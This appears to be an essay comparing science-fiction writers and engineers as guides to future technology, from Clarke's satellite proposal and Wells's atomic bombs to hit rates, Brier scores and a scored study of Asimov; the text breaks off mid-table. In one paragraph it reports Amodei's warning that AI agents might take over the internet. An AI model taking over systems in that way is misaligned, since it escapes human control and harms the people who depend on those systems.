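# Science-fiction writers and working engineers as guides to future technology, and the Singularity's origin in fiction

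## The question and the two kinds of guide

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. Most of the paper concerns the brain and how a very large artificial neural network might come to think. But Good also argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, so people would never need to invent anything else, provided they could keep the first one under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction had made this point, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He meant the remark for specialists; according to his note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints with the passage, the paper grew out of talks at a conference in a Los Angeles neuropsychiatric institute in 1962 and at an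 electrical engineers' meeting in 1963.

Good's argument later became part of the idea of the technological Singularity, Vernor Vinge's name for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Good at length. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science, but most readers knew him for his novels. A novelist was therefore the chief populariser of an idea that now turns up in arguments about government policy. Whether that should count against the idea depends partly on whether the people who imagine future technology or the people who build it are the better guides to it.

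In the argument over artificial intelligence, "science fiction" is mostly an insult. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told American policymakers that predictions of human extinction and of the loss of half of all American jobs were nonsense. "It's science fiction," he said in an interview reported by Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the dangers far more seriously, but he also complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* about alarmists whose language recalled religion or science fiction. His essay opens with a scene from a science-fiction film. He thinks that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong.

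The science writer Philip Ball objects to this deference to builders. When two Anthropic researchers, one of whom was leaving the company, warned of extinction in September 2026, journalists mostly assumed that the people making the technology must know best. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called the lack of interrogation dismaying. Huang and Amodei also disagree, though both run companies that build the technology, so a legislator who defers to builders must still decide which of them to believe. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that Amodei warned that same month that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

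Arthur C. Clarke, the British author of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a bold advocate of science fiction as a guide to the future. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), quoted at length in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), he supposed that no more than one per cent of science-fiction readers would make reliable prophets, but that almost all reliable prophets would be readers or writers of science fiction. Even if he was right on both counts, a science-fiction reader picked at random would have at most a one per cent chance of being a reliable guide. Clarke's claim supports reading science fiction as training for forecasters, but it gives no reason to believe what the writers forecast.

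### Who is being compared, and on what

In this report, a *science-fiction writer* is someone known mainly for published speculative fiction, whatever their training. A *practitioner*, or working engineer, is an engineer or researcher who works on the technology in question. This definition excludes Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who argued on the eve of the Wright brothers' first flight that no practical flying machine was possible. Many of the "experts" in popular collections of bad predictions were likewise eminent in a neighboring field, so their mistakes are poor evidence about engineers.

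A *forecast* is a claim about the future that someone can check, with a date or a horizon attached. "Prediction" is a looser word. In the University of Warwick's *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration*, the astronomer Elizabeth Stanway points out that it covers both reasoning from present knowledge and something closer to second sight, and that headlines about "eerie" novels exploit the confusion. Many serious statements about the future aren't forecasts either. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out, which no outcome could show to be false. He came closer to a forecast when he adopted, as a working assumption, a very strong chance that it arrives within the next few years. That would be a forecast if it gave a number instead of "very strong" and a specific year instead of "the next few years".

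People who ask for guidance about a technology may want to know whether it is possible, when it will come, what it will do to society, or what about it deserves worry. A person can be good at answering one of these questions and bad at answering another.

Clarke was candid that he meant *Profiles of the Future* as a guide to the limits of the possible. He wrote that his concern was "with what, not with when", and with a few exceptions he left out society too. The dates in his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, show why it was prudent not to focus on when. In the novel, a rocket hits the Moon in 1959, people orbit the Earth in 1970, and they land on the Moon in 1978. The first date was exact, but the other two events happened nine years earlier than he predicted.

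Almost everyone who wrote about space flight got its social side wrong. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* notes that Robert Heinlein, the American novelist, had private enterprise build most of his early Moon rockets. William Tenn was unusual in giving the job to giant government institutions, in a 1946 story. *Prediction* also notes that many stories of the first landing left out the television audience, though *Prelude to Space* included one. According to the encyclopedia, science fiction has nevertheless been slightly more successful at predicting politics and society than technology, a judgment based on wide reading rather than a count of predictions.

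Warnings are harder to assess than forecasts, because if people heed a warning, what it describes does not happen, and it looks like a failed forecast. Big Issue magazine observes that few authors claim to predict, though they may admit to warning, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likewise says the genre emphasises what could happen over what will. Huang asks policymakers not to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that have not materialised, but no warning could meet that standard in time to prevent the harm. His better argument is that fear also does harm, and that scaring companies and workers away from AI is the greater danger. Judging between a warning and that reply requires knowing how probable the harm is, how bad it would be, and what would be lost by taking the precaution. A good story can bring the harm to mind, but it does not supply any of those estimates.

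### The overlap, and Clarke's satellites

The two groups overlap so much that careless comparisons between them are worthless. Isaac Asimov, famous for his robot stories, was a biochemist. Heinlein trained as a naval officer. Nevil Shute, who wrote a novel about metal fatigue in aircraft, had worked for years as an aeronautical engineer. Some scientists also wrote fiction. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who did the first solid theoretical work on space travel, wrote stories about it, and even Newcomb published a novel that featured antigravity.

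Clarke's proposal of the communications satellite is both the hardest case and the most celebrated. It was not science fiction, and in 1945 Clarke was hardly yet a science-fiction writer, though the science-fiction novelist Peter F. Hamilton calls it one of the best examples of what people take to be a science-fiction writer's job, in The New Republic's *Can Science Fiction Writers Predict Technology's Future?*. Clarke was then in the Royal Air Force, working on early-warning radar, according to RealClearHistory's *Wireless World* (2018). He first raised the idea in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945 and circulated a typed memorandum in May. Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* records that the full article went to the RAF censor in July and appeared in October. The editor changed Clarke's title, "The Future of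 World Communications", to "Extra-Terrestrial Relays".

Clarke's article in Wireless World (1945) starts from an engineering problem. A television transmitter reached about a hundred miles, so covering even a small country required a chain of repeaters at most fifty miles apart, and no chain could cross an ocean. Clarke's solution came from orbital mechanics. A body just above the atmosphere must travel at about 8 km per second to stay up, and it circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Farther out, gravity is weaker, so the body moves more slowly, and its path is longer. At 42,000 km from the Earth's centre, one circuit takes 24 hours. A station orbiting above the equator at that distance keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and appears fixed in the sky, so an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. Three such stations would cover the globe.

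Clarke then calculated the power needed. For a simple aerial radiating *P* watts, the field strength at a distance of *d* metres is 6.85 × √*P* ÷ *d* volts per metre. Delivering the American FM radio standard of 50 millionths of a volt per metre from 42,000 km away would take about 94 kW. An array of aerials aimed at the Earth would concentrate the signal about 80 times, cutting the power needed to 1.2 kW. If a fifth of that field strength was enough, as Clarke thought it might be, 50 watts would do. The London television service had needed about 3 kW to reach less than 50 miles.

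Syncom 3 reached this orbit in August 1964, and the first commercial satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. More than 500 satellites were working there in 2021. Hamilton is too generous in writing that Clarke extrapolated "perfectly". Clarke's stations had living quarters, laboratories and a crew relieved by regular rocket. His first suggestion for powering them was a steam boiler heated by mirrors, though he allowed that photoelectric devices might do better. He also thought atomic-powered rockets would probably arrive in less than twenty years, but none has yet flown to the planets. And he advised against spending much on long-distance relay chains, though satellites were still two decades away.

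Clarke was much better at predicting what was possible than when it would happen. His article gave no date for the idea that made him famous, and its plainest dated claim was wrong. He later recalled that he hadn't tried to patent the satellite because he never dreamed of seeing experimental models while he was in his forties. That recollection is slightly at odds with the article, in which he gave the local networks that were soon to be built a working life of perhaps only 20 to 30 years.

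To decide which group a success belongs to, it is sensible to classify each forecast separately, by its maker's role at the time and the medium in which it appeared. A forecast is a science-fiction writer's if the public then knew the person mainly for fiction. It is a practitioner's if the public did not, and the person worked on the technology concerned. Any other forecast belongs to neither group. The medium (story, popular non-fiction or technical paper) is recorded separately, because people take different amounts of care in each. By this rule, Clarke's radio relay of 1945 is a practitioner's work in a technical paper. The atomic rocket in the same article belongs to neither group, since Clarke's job was radar. *Profiles of the Future*, published seventeen years later, is a science-fiction writer's popular non-fiction.

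For an event in a story to count as a forecast, the author must also have vouched for it outside the story before the outcome was known. Clarke claimed the 1959 Moon impact in *Prelude to Space* as a "direct hit", but only afterwards. That is *hindsight selection*, which means picking out the successes once the outcome is known and leaving the misses uncounted. The condition also protects writers from being faulted for events they never vouched for. Seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the top of Everest, Asimov published a story in which nobody would ever climb it, and it would be silly to mark him down for that.

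### How to keep score

Hamilton lists a handful of successes and concludes that science fiction has about the same hit rate as a professional clairvoyant. He may be right, but his list leaves out the failures needed to calculate a rate. The *hit rate* is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total number of correct and incorrect forecasts, excluding ambiguous ones.

A group's forecasting accuracy means little unless we also know the horizon and difficulty of its forecasts. The *horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A group that forecasts next year's products should be right more often than one that forecasts the next half-century, even if its judgment is no better. Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that scored old technology forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counted a horizon of ten years or more as long-term. The *difficulty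 rating* is a scorer's estimate of how far a forecast departed from what people expected when it was made. A scale might run from 1, for what everybody already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to.

Two more measures can be used when forecasters state probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About nine in ten of the things they call 90 per cent likely should happen. The *Brier score*, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not.

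Take an invented forecaster who made six forecasts in 2000 about the year 2020, a horizon of twenty years.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Difficulty | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | happened | 0.01 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | happened | 0.01 |
| C | 0.9 | 4 | did not happen | 0.81 |
| D | 0.6 | 4 | happened | 0.16 |
| E | 0.6 | 3 | did not happen | 0.36 |
| F | 0.6 | 4 | ambiguous | left out |

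Three of the five clear cases came true, a hit rate of 60 per cent, but A and B were common knowledge, and without them the rate is one in three. A lenient scorer who counted F as a hit would report four out of six, or 67 per cent, and a strict scorer who counted it as a miss would report 50 per cent. The squared gaps add up to 1.35, which over five forecasts makes a Brier score of 0.27. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. The forecaster did worse than that because of C, a confident mistake. Forecasts of 0.6 throughout would have given the same hit rate, exact calibration and a Brier score of 0.24.

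Five cases are far too few to judge anyone's calibration, and a single forecast is no use for this at all. Evan Hubinger, one of the two Anthropic researchers whose warnings Ball criticises, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above ten per cent. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will not show that he was wrong. Judging such a number requires the forecaster's record, or the record of the method used, on many other questions. Science-fiction writers seldom attached probabilities to their predictions, so one can usually measure only how often they were right and rate how difficult the predictions were. Amodei's charge that outsiders are miscalibrated concerns stated confidence, so testing it would require a series of numerical forecasts on the same questions from people who build AI systems and people who do not.

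## How a story comes to match a later technology

A hit rate does not reflect how each forecast came to match its outcome. This is a serious gap for science fiction, because a story can resemble a later machine even if its author foresaw nothing. *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters*, by the science-fiction writer James Cambias, traces the genre's predictions to three sources. Some writers are technologists, or know some, and tell readers about work that has not yet reached the popular science magazines. Occasionally an engineer reads a story and decides that the device in it could work. Most often, Cambias thinks, a writer invents a device because the plot or theme needs one, and somebody else later happens to invent something like it.

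His list omits extrapolation, in which a writer looks at where a technology is heading and works out the next step. Many readers suppose this is what science-fiction writers do. Adding it gives four ways a story can come to match a later technology: reporting, extrapolation, influence and coincidence.

Part of science fiction's reputation for prediction comes from writers reporting what engineers were already doing. Clarke had friends in both the American and the Russian space programmes, and Cambias says Clarke could fill a whole novel with what they had told him since his last one. Jules Verne sent his travellers to the Moon from a giant cannon, and H. G. Wells used antigravity. Fictional spaceships became rockets after engineers had begun building real ones, and writers then took credit for the prediction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that *No Highway*, a 1948 novel about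 metal fatigue by the former aeronautical engineer Nevil Shute, appeared shortly before several aircraft crashed because of it. Matches like these show that a writer knew whom to listen to or had once worked in the field, and the foresight belongs to the people doing the work.

Extrapolation is better evidence of a writer's own foresight, since someone who reasons well from a trend once may do it again. In *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, serialized in 1965–66, Frederik Pohl gave everyone a portable link to a distant computer that served as telephone, credit card, alarm clock and reference library. Vernor Vinge's story "The Accomplice" (1967) is about the theft of computer time to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. Computers were getting cheaper in those years and people had begun to share them over telephone lines, so both writers had a trend to follow. Earlier writers had also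 extrapolated, but they did not foresee the transistor, so they gave their starships computers weighing ten or twenty tons.

A story can match a later discovery by coincidence. In Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist declares that one grain of matter contains enough energy to raise 100,000 tons nearly two miles, which would take about 3 trillion joules. If Cromie meant the unit of weight, a grain is 0.065 grams, and by Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² that much matter is equivalent to about 6 trillion joules. Cromie was right to within a factor of two. But Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the year after the novel appeared, and Einstein published his equation ten years after it, so Cromie was almost certainly just lucky.

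### Wells, Soddy, Rutherford and Szilard

The most famous match involves all four routes. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, a chemist named Holsten learns in 1933 how to make atoms disintegrate. Practical atomic power follows about twenty years later, and in 1956 atomic bombs destroy the great cities in a world war.

Wells got his physics from Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Ernest Rutherford at McGill University in Montreal. *From Alchemy to Atomic War* (Sclove 1989) describes how the two men realised in 1901 that thorium was turning into another element. By 1903 they were convinced that the energy of radioactivity came from inside the atom, and that ordinary elements probably held comparable amounts. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the energy at about a million times that of the same weight of any known explosive. Soddy gave public lectures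 on these findings in 1908 and turned them into a book for lay readers, *Interpretation of Radium* (1909).

Wells (1914) dedicated *The World Set Free* to Soddy's book and acknowledged that long passages of the novel came from its eleventh chapter. Soddy had imagined people using atomic power to water the deserts, thaw the poles and make the world a Garden of Eden. Wells's fictional Professor Rufus tells an Edinburgh audience that fourteen ounces of uranium hold at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal, and he ends his lecture with deserts transformed, poles free of ice and a world that is "once more Eden". Soddy had also compared the chemist's surprise at radium to that of an architect who learns that his bricks are a powerful explosive, an illustration that The Spectator (1909) singled out for praise. Rufus also speaks of bricks, which turn out to be treasure boxes full of force. Scientific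 American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) traced the bomb to Soddy in a review published the same year as the novel.

Wells added the bombs, the war and the argument that separate sovereign states could not survive such weapons. Soddy's public warning of atomic war, which Sclove describes, came in 1915, a year after the novel. Neither man knew how to release the energy. Soddy admitted that there was "no hint of how even to begin the quest". In the novel, Holsten blows up a speck of bismuth, which becomes a radioactive gas and finally gold, but the real discovery involved no such process.

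The 1933 date was luck. In a 1921 preface, Wells said he had put off his world war until 1956 partly to give the chemist time to make his discovery, and partly, he supposed, from a wish not to shock sceptical readers and a less creditable urge to hedge. He called himself "rather a slow prophet", since the military aeroplane had arrived some twenty years ahead of his forecast, and said that the misses in *The World Set Free* far outnumbered the hits. He did vouch for atomic energy outside the story, long before anyone could know the outcome, but he thought 1956 "or for that matter 2056" might be soon enough, which is too wide a range to really count as a date.

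On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, by then the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History gives a fuller version, in which he called the energy "a very poor kind of thing". He was discussing experiments with John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator, which fired protons at atoms. A proton that broke up a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but this happened so rarely that the beam as a whole consumed more energy than it yielded. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) considers the remark perfectly reasonable in that context, and Europhysics News (2011) agrees that it was true of a single reaction.

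A chain reaction is different because each reaction sets off the next, so nobody has to supply energy for every one, as Cockcroft and Walton did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin, thought of one while waiting at a London traffic light, within weeks of reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. A nucleus repels a proton but not a neutron, which has no electric charge. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, and there was enough of it in one place, each of the two could split another nucleus, giving four neutrons, then eight. After eighty doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

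Szilard did not know of such an element. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and other physicists showed little interest. Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck in England with such fantastic ideas. In the key experiment, in 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split.

Rutherford may not have believed his moonshine remark, now a stock example of the mistakes by distinguished scientists that Clarke tried to explain. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford saw the danger of a new weapon and deliberately talked down atomic energy to postpone it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* likewise reports that he feared people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark was not an honest forecast and is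 little evidence of Rutherford's judgment, though practitioners may have reasons not to say what they think. If Jenkin is wrong, the defence that Rutherford meant only proton beams still looks too generous. In the version that his biographer A. S. Eve printed in 1939, Rutherford said that we could not control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent and were not likely ever to be able to do so, and the performance of one accelerator could not justify that "ever".

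Wells took the idea that atomic energy might one day be usable from Soddy, who had discovered the transmutation of thorium with Rutherford. The disagreement was therefore between two working scientists, not between a novelist and a physicist, and the novel would not have helped a reader in 1914 decide which scientist to believe.

Wells influenced Szilard, though less directly than the legend suggests. Szilard read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. He recalled decades later that it had impressed him greatly but that he had taken it for mere fiction, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that he did not credit it with inspiring the chain reaction. By his own account, Rutherford's dismissal set him thinking. Wells contributed nothing to the physics, but his novel prepared Szilard to take the consequences of a chain reaction seriously before any experiment had shown that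 one would work. When Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

### Two cases that look stranger than they are

Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline" appeared in the magazine *Astounding* in March 1944, while the American atomic bomb was still secret. It outlined such a bomb, and a federal agent visited the magazine's offices, according to Scientific American's *Science Fiction*. Presumably the authorities wondered whether someone on the project had talked. But published physics could also explain the story. Hahn and Strassmann had published their fission result openly before the war, and physicists everywhere had discussed it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that stories about atomic energy became much more accurate in the early 1940s, when Robert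 Heinlein and Lester del Rey also published some. One would expect this if the writers were reading the physicists. "Deadline" also came out only seventeen months before Hiroshima, so Cartmill was describing something that other people were already building.

In Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), Americans launch three men from Florida, as they did in 1969. The encyclopedia calls the launch site, not far from Cape Canaveral, "quite accidental", which is slightly unfair because Verne had a physical reason for choosing it. His characters want the Moon to pass directly overhead when they fire, so they must be within 28 degrees of the equator, and in the United States that leaves only Florida and the southern tip of Texas. American rocket engineers also wanted a southerly site, because the Earth's surface moves faster there and gives an eastbound rocket a better start. Their reason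 differed from Verne's, but they too were looking for a southern site in the United States. The matching crew size is even less impressive, because a novelist who wants conversation in a small capsule will probably choose a crew of two to five and has a fair chance of picking three. The launch method doesn't match, since Verne's crew is fired from a gun, which would have killed them.

### How many matches to expect from luck

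Single cases like these can always be disputed, so it helps to estimate how many matches would occur if no writer had any foresight. Suppose that science-fiction writers have imagined 2,000 devices, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of resembling something built later. The expected number of matches is 2,000 × 0.02 = 40. Chance would usually produce between 28 and 52, and the probability of getting none is less than one in a hundred million billion. A magazine article on predictions that came true could draw on those 40 matches and would leave out the 1,960 failures. Clarke made the same kind of hindsight selection with his own Moon rocket.

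Luck alone would also make some writers look like prophets. If the same 2,000 devices were divided evenly among a hundred writers, about six of the writers would have two or more matches, and there is an even chance that at least one would have three or more.

Two thousand devices is a realistic number, since *Doraemon*, a single Japanese comic about a robot cat from the twenty-second century, has 1,963 gadgets by a count cited in *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (Tran, 2025). Tran analysed 379 of them and looked for modern equivalents using ChatGPT, other search tools and fan discussions on Reddit. One gadget, from 1979, is a box that studies an artist's style and produces new comics in it, which sounds like generative AI. Other matches are looser. For a door that opens onto anywhere within 100,000 light years, the equivalents include delivery drones, high-speed trains and virtual reality. Tran was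 looking for design ideas, not scoring predictions, so the loose matches aren't a fault in the study, but they show how much the number of matches depends on what counts as a resemblance. If a looser standard raises the chance of a match for each of 2,000 devices from 2 to 10 per cent, then with no change in the writers' foresight, the expected number of matches rises from 40 to 200.

The chance of a match is also higher than it would be if writers and engineers chose their inventions at random, because both respond to the same wants. People would like to clean less, travel faster and understand foreigners, and Tran found that the needs behind the gadgets had hardly changed even where the means were different. A story about a machine that cleans the house will therefore eventually match some real technology, at least roughly.

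Cambias calls his colleagues Texas sharpshooters, after the man who empties his pistol at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The misses he lists include antigravity, faster-than-light travel, telepathy and force fields, all staples of the genre for decades. No one knows how many misses there are for each hit. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says a dozen, while *Science Fiction*, a science-fiction writer's article in Scientific American, says there have been as many misses as hits. The same writer had published a story about the deliberate spread of false news sixteen years earlier, well before Facebook. He says he had not foreseen the phenomenon and had written the story as a parody of fad diets and alien abductions.

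### The writers' denial, and the cars of 1900

Many science-fiction writers would rather not be judged as forecasters. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." She told Smithsonian's *How America’s Leading Science Fiction Authors Are Shaping Your Future* that the future is "a safe, sterile laboratory for trying out ideas in". Her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*, about a people without fixed sexes, was a way of thinking about sex in her own society. Anyone who excuses the genre's misses on these grounds can't count its matches with later technology as successful predictions, though admirers of the genre sometimes do.

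The novelist Ken Liu (2026) argues in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* that writers could not predict technology even if they tried. Before a breakthrough, he says, many solutions to a problem compete, and each could plausibly win. A run of unrelated events, such as a war, a bankruptcy or a new oil field, gives one of them a lead. The lead attracts money and talent, the solution improves faster, and its rivals disappear. Looking back, people mistake the results of winning for its causes and tell a story in which the winner was always going to win.

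Liu's main example is the car. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American cars ran on steam, 38 per cent on electricity and 22 per cent on petrol. Steam cars were quiet, needed no gearbox and had engines that many mechanics understood, but the boiler could take half an hour to heat and the water froze in winter. Electric cars started at once and held some early speed records, but had a limited range. Petrol cars were noisy, dirty and prone to stalling, and the driver had to start them with a hand crank that could injure the inexperienced. Their advantages were a somewhat longer range and quick refuelling. Historians have since attributed the success of petrol cars to cheap Texan oil, the electric starter, Henry Ford, bad roads, the slow spread of electricity to the towns, and many other factors.

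If the argument is sound, it counts against engineers too. An engineer in 1900 could not foresee the oil or the bankruptcies any better than a novelist could. Thomas Edison, the most trusted inventor of the day, was working on batteries for electric cars. Liu says that even "rigorous futurists" see only competing solutions. He identifies one handicap peculiar to novelists, who must choose a winner and then build a world in which the choice makes sense, with heroes, villains and a satisfying ending. Engineers have a different handicap, which is a strong interest in believing in the technology they have spent decades on, such as steam engines.

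But writers and engineers are equally placed only when rival technologies begin to compete. Evidence then comes in about costs, breakdowns and sales, and people in the industry see it first. Once petrol cars had electric starters, a good engineer had reason to favour them, while a novelist who knew no engineers might not have heard about the starter. The engineers' advantage is mostly in short-range forecasts, which is one more reason to compare forecasts only at similar horizons.

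The car example does not show that prediction is impossible. All three types of car suggested that motor vehicles would replace horses, and someone could have predicted this in 1900 without knowing which type would win. A forecaster could also have given each type a probability of winning. Using market shares as the probabilities would have produced a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.22 from giving each type one chance in three (lower is better), though one race is far too little to judge a method by. Electric cars are also now displacing petrol ones, so a novelist who chose them in 1900 was wrong about 1930 but may turn out to be right about 2050. Liu has a strong case against naming a single winning design at long range, but that is not enough to support his claim that science fiction can *never* predict the future.

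### When the story helps to build the machine

The Taser is the best-attested case Cambias could find of an invention that came out of a story, but he hedges even this one. He writes that it was "apparently" inspired by the electric rifle in the Tom Swift books, a series of boys' adventures, and that its name "supposedly" stands for "Tom A. Swift's Electric Rifle". Heinlein described remote-controlled mechanical hands in his 1942 story "Waldo", and engineers took the name "waldo" from him. The shared name makes the match look closer, but it does not show that they also took the idea. The laser had little in common with fictional ray-guns, but writers took the name from the real technology and gave it to their old ray-guns.

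A match between a story and a later technology is weaker evidence of foresight if the story influenced the engineers. Suppose that engineers working independently eventually build 20 per cent of the devices imagined by perceptive writers and 2 per cent of those imagined by everyone else. A match is then ten times as likely if the writer is perceptive, so it is strong evidence of foresight. Now suppose that engineers read the stories and, half the time, successfully copy a device, whoever imagined it. The other half of the time, the original rates apply. A perceptive writer's device now gets built with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and anyone else's with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. A match is now only about 1.2 times as likely if the writer is perceptive, so it is very weak evidence of foresight.

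Engineers cannot copy everything they find in fiction. Generations of them have grown up with stories about antigravity and warp drives, and nobody has built either. So when a copied device works, the writer at least picked something possible. The match is much weaker evidence of whether anyone would have built the device without the story, or when. The same caution applies when an engineer forecasts a product and then makes it.

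It is hard to establish how often stories have this effect. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, for six spellings of "science fiction". They found 83 papers that used the term. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a film genre in a study of recommendations. The other 52 made up less than 1 per cent of the total, and 21 of them named a particular work or author. One of the papers is a discussion from 1992 in which Vinge took part. In the clearest case of inspiration, Niklas Elmqvist and colleagues in 2008 credited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, whose spaceships travel by folding space, for a technique that folds the space on a computer screen.

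Of the 52 papers, 37 appeared in 2010 or later, but Jordan and colleagues did not adjust for the number of papers the conference published each year, so the rise may partly reflect the conference's growth. They also gave no statistic for agreement among the people who classified the papers. The larger difficulty is that researchers can mention a story without having taken an idea from it, for example by naming a talking car from television just to liven up an introduction. A researcher may also owe a career to a novel and never say so, and Jordan and colleagues suspect that the explicit mentions are only a fraction of the real influence. In *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), an outline of a doctoral project, Jordan describes the existing evidence as typically anecdotal.

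David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, introduced the term "diegetic prototype" in *The Future is Now* (2010). "Diegetic" means belonging to the world of the story, and a diegetic prototype is a technology that does not yet exist, or barely does, but works perfectly on screen, so that an audience can see what it is for and come to want it. The gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* is an example. John Underkoffler, who advised the filmmakers, had worked on such interfaces as a researcher, and in 2010 he demonstrated a working version at the TED conference. He put his own research into the film, the film made it famous, and he went on building it, so it is wrong to credit the film with predicting the machine.

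Smithsonian reports that Disney and Tesco have commissioned the novelist Cory Doctorow to write stories about people using possible products, which help a firm decide whether to develop them. At the MIT Media Lab, Sophia Brueckner and Dan Novy had students build devices based on their reading. One group worked from a scene in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and made electrodes that let one person's gesture move another person's hand. This is not evidence that Gibson foresaw the technology, because the students were assigned to copy him. Brueckner and Novy also found that many of their incoming students had never read any science fiction, which casts doubt on the idea that it steers engineering.

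Project Hieroglyph was the most deliberate attempt to influence engineers. In 2011 the novelist Neal Stephenson complained that the United States had stopped attempting big projects, and that science-fiction writers were partly to blame because they no longer supplied inspiring visions. He called the old visions, such as the spaceship and the robot, "hieroglyphs", simple symbols that everybody recognises and that let thousands of engineers work towards the same goal without anyone directing them. The president of Arizona State University challenged him to produce new ones, which led to the anthology *Hieroglyph* (2014). Its centrepiece is a steel tower about twenty kilometres high.

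Cambias, who had a story in the book, thinks it was a fine anthology but failed because it created no hieroglyphs. He says most of the stories dealt with matters that anyone could have read about in a newspaper in 2012, and that nobody apart from Stephenson was seriously talking about building the tower. In his view failure was unavoidable, because writers who set out to solve present problems tie themselves to the present, whereas the rocket, the robot and the ray-gun came from people who only wanted a good story. His point about the newspapers is fair, but he was judging the book's influence about a year after it came out, and the Taser came some sixty years after Tom Swift's rifle. Cambias concludes that anyone who wants specific predictions is probably better off asking technologists than science-fiction writers, though he doesn't count how many predictions either group got right.

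## Scored records of science-fiction writers

In 2022 the research consultancy Arb counted how many predictions three famous science-fiction writers had got right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the count. He had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and sceptics kept asking how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. The economist Tyler Cowen added that pointing to people famous for having been right would not answer the question.

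In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, who had probably given the matter some thought, and whose fame did not depend on their accuracy. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", googled it and took the names that came up, which were Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He says he did not do the same exercise with anyone else and then discard the results.

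This is a good but incomplete precaution against hindsight selection. Writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have been less likely to stay in print and be counted among the Big Three. These three also wrote a great deal of non-fiction about science, unlike most novelists, so their results may overstate how well science-fiction writers in general predict technology.

### How the scorers worked

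The consultancy gathered digital copies of as much of the three writers' non-fiction as it could find. The 475 files of books, essays and interviews covered about a third of the writers' non-fiction. The researchers picked out predictions by pattern-matching and by reading, and contractors helped to score them. The work took about eight weeks. Anyone who found a mistake could claim $5 for each spreadsheet cell that had to change.

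A prediction scored 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. The scorers also noted whether it concerned what a technology could do, how technology would affect the economy, or how it would affect culture. They threw out predictions that had nothing to do with technology. Finally they rated difficulty from 1 to 5:

- 1: already generally known
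- 2: the consensus of experts
- 3: speculative, but in line with a trend
- 4: beyond the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Very few predictions earned a 5, so Karnofsky groups the 4s and 5s together as "difficult".

The scorers used no fiction because Karnofsky wanted to judge the three writers on something they were not famous for. The study therefore measures how well three novelists did as essayists, and it cannot show how far to trust their novels.

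### The results

Karnofsky's tables cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead whose target dates had arrived. The hit rate leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

| Writer | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | All | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
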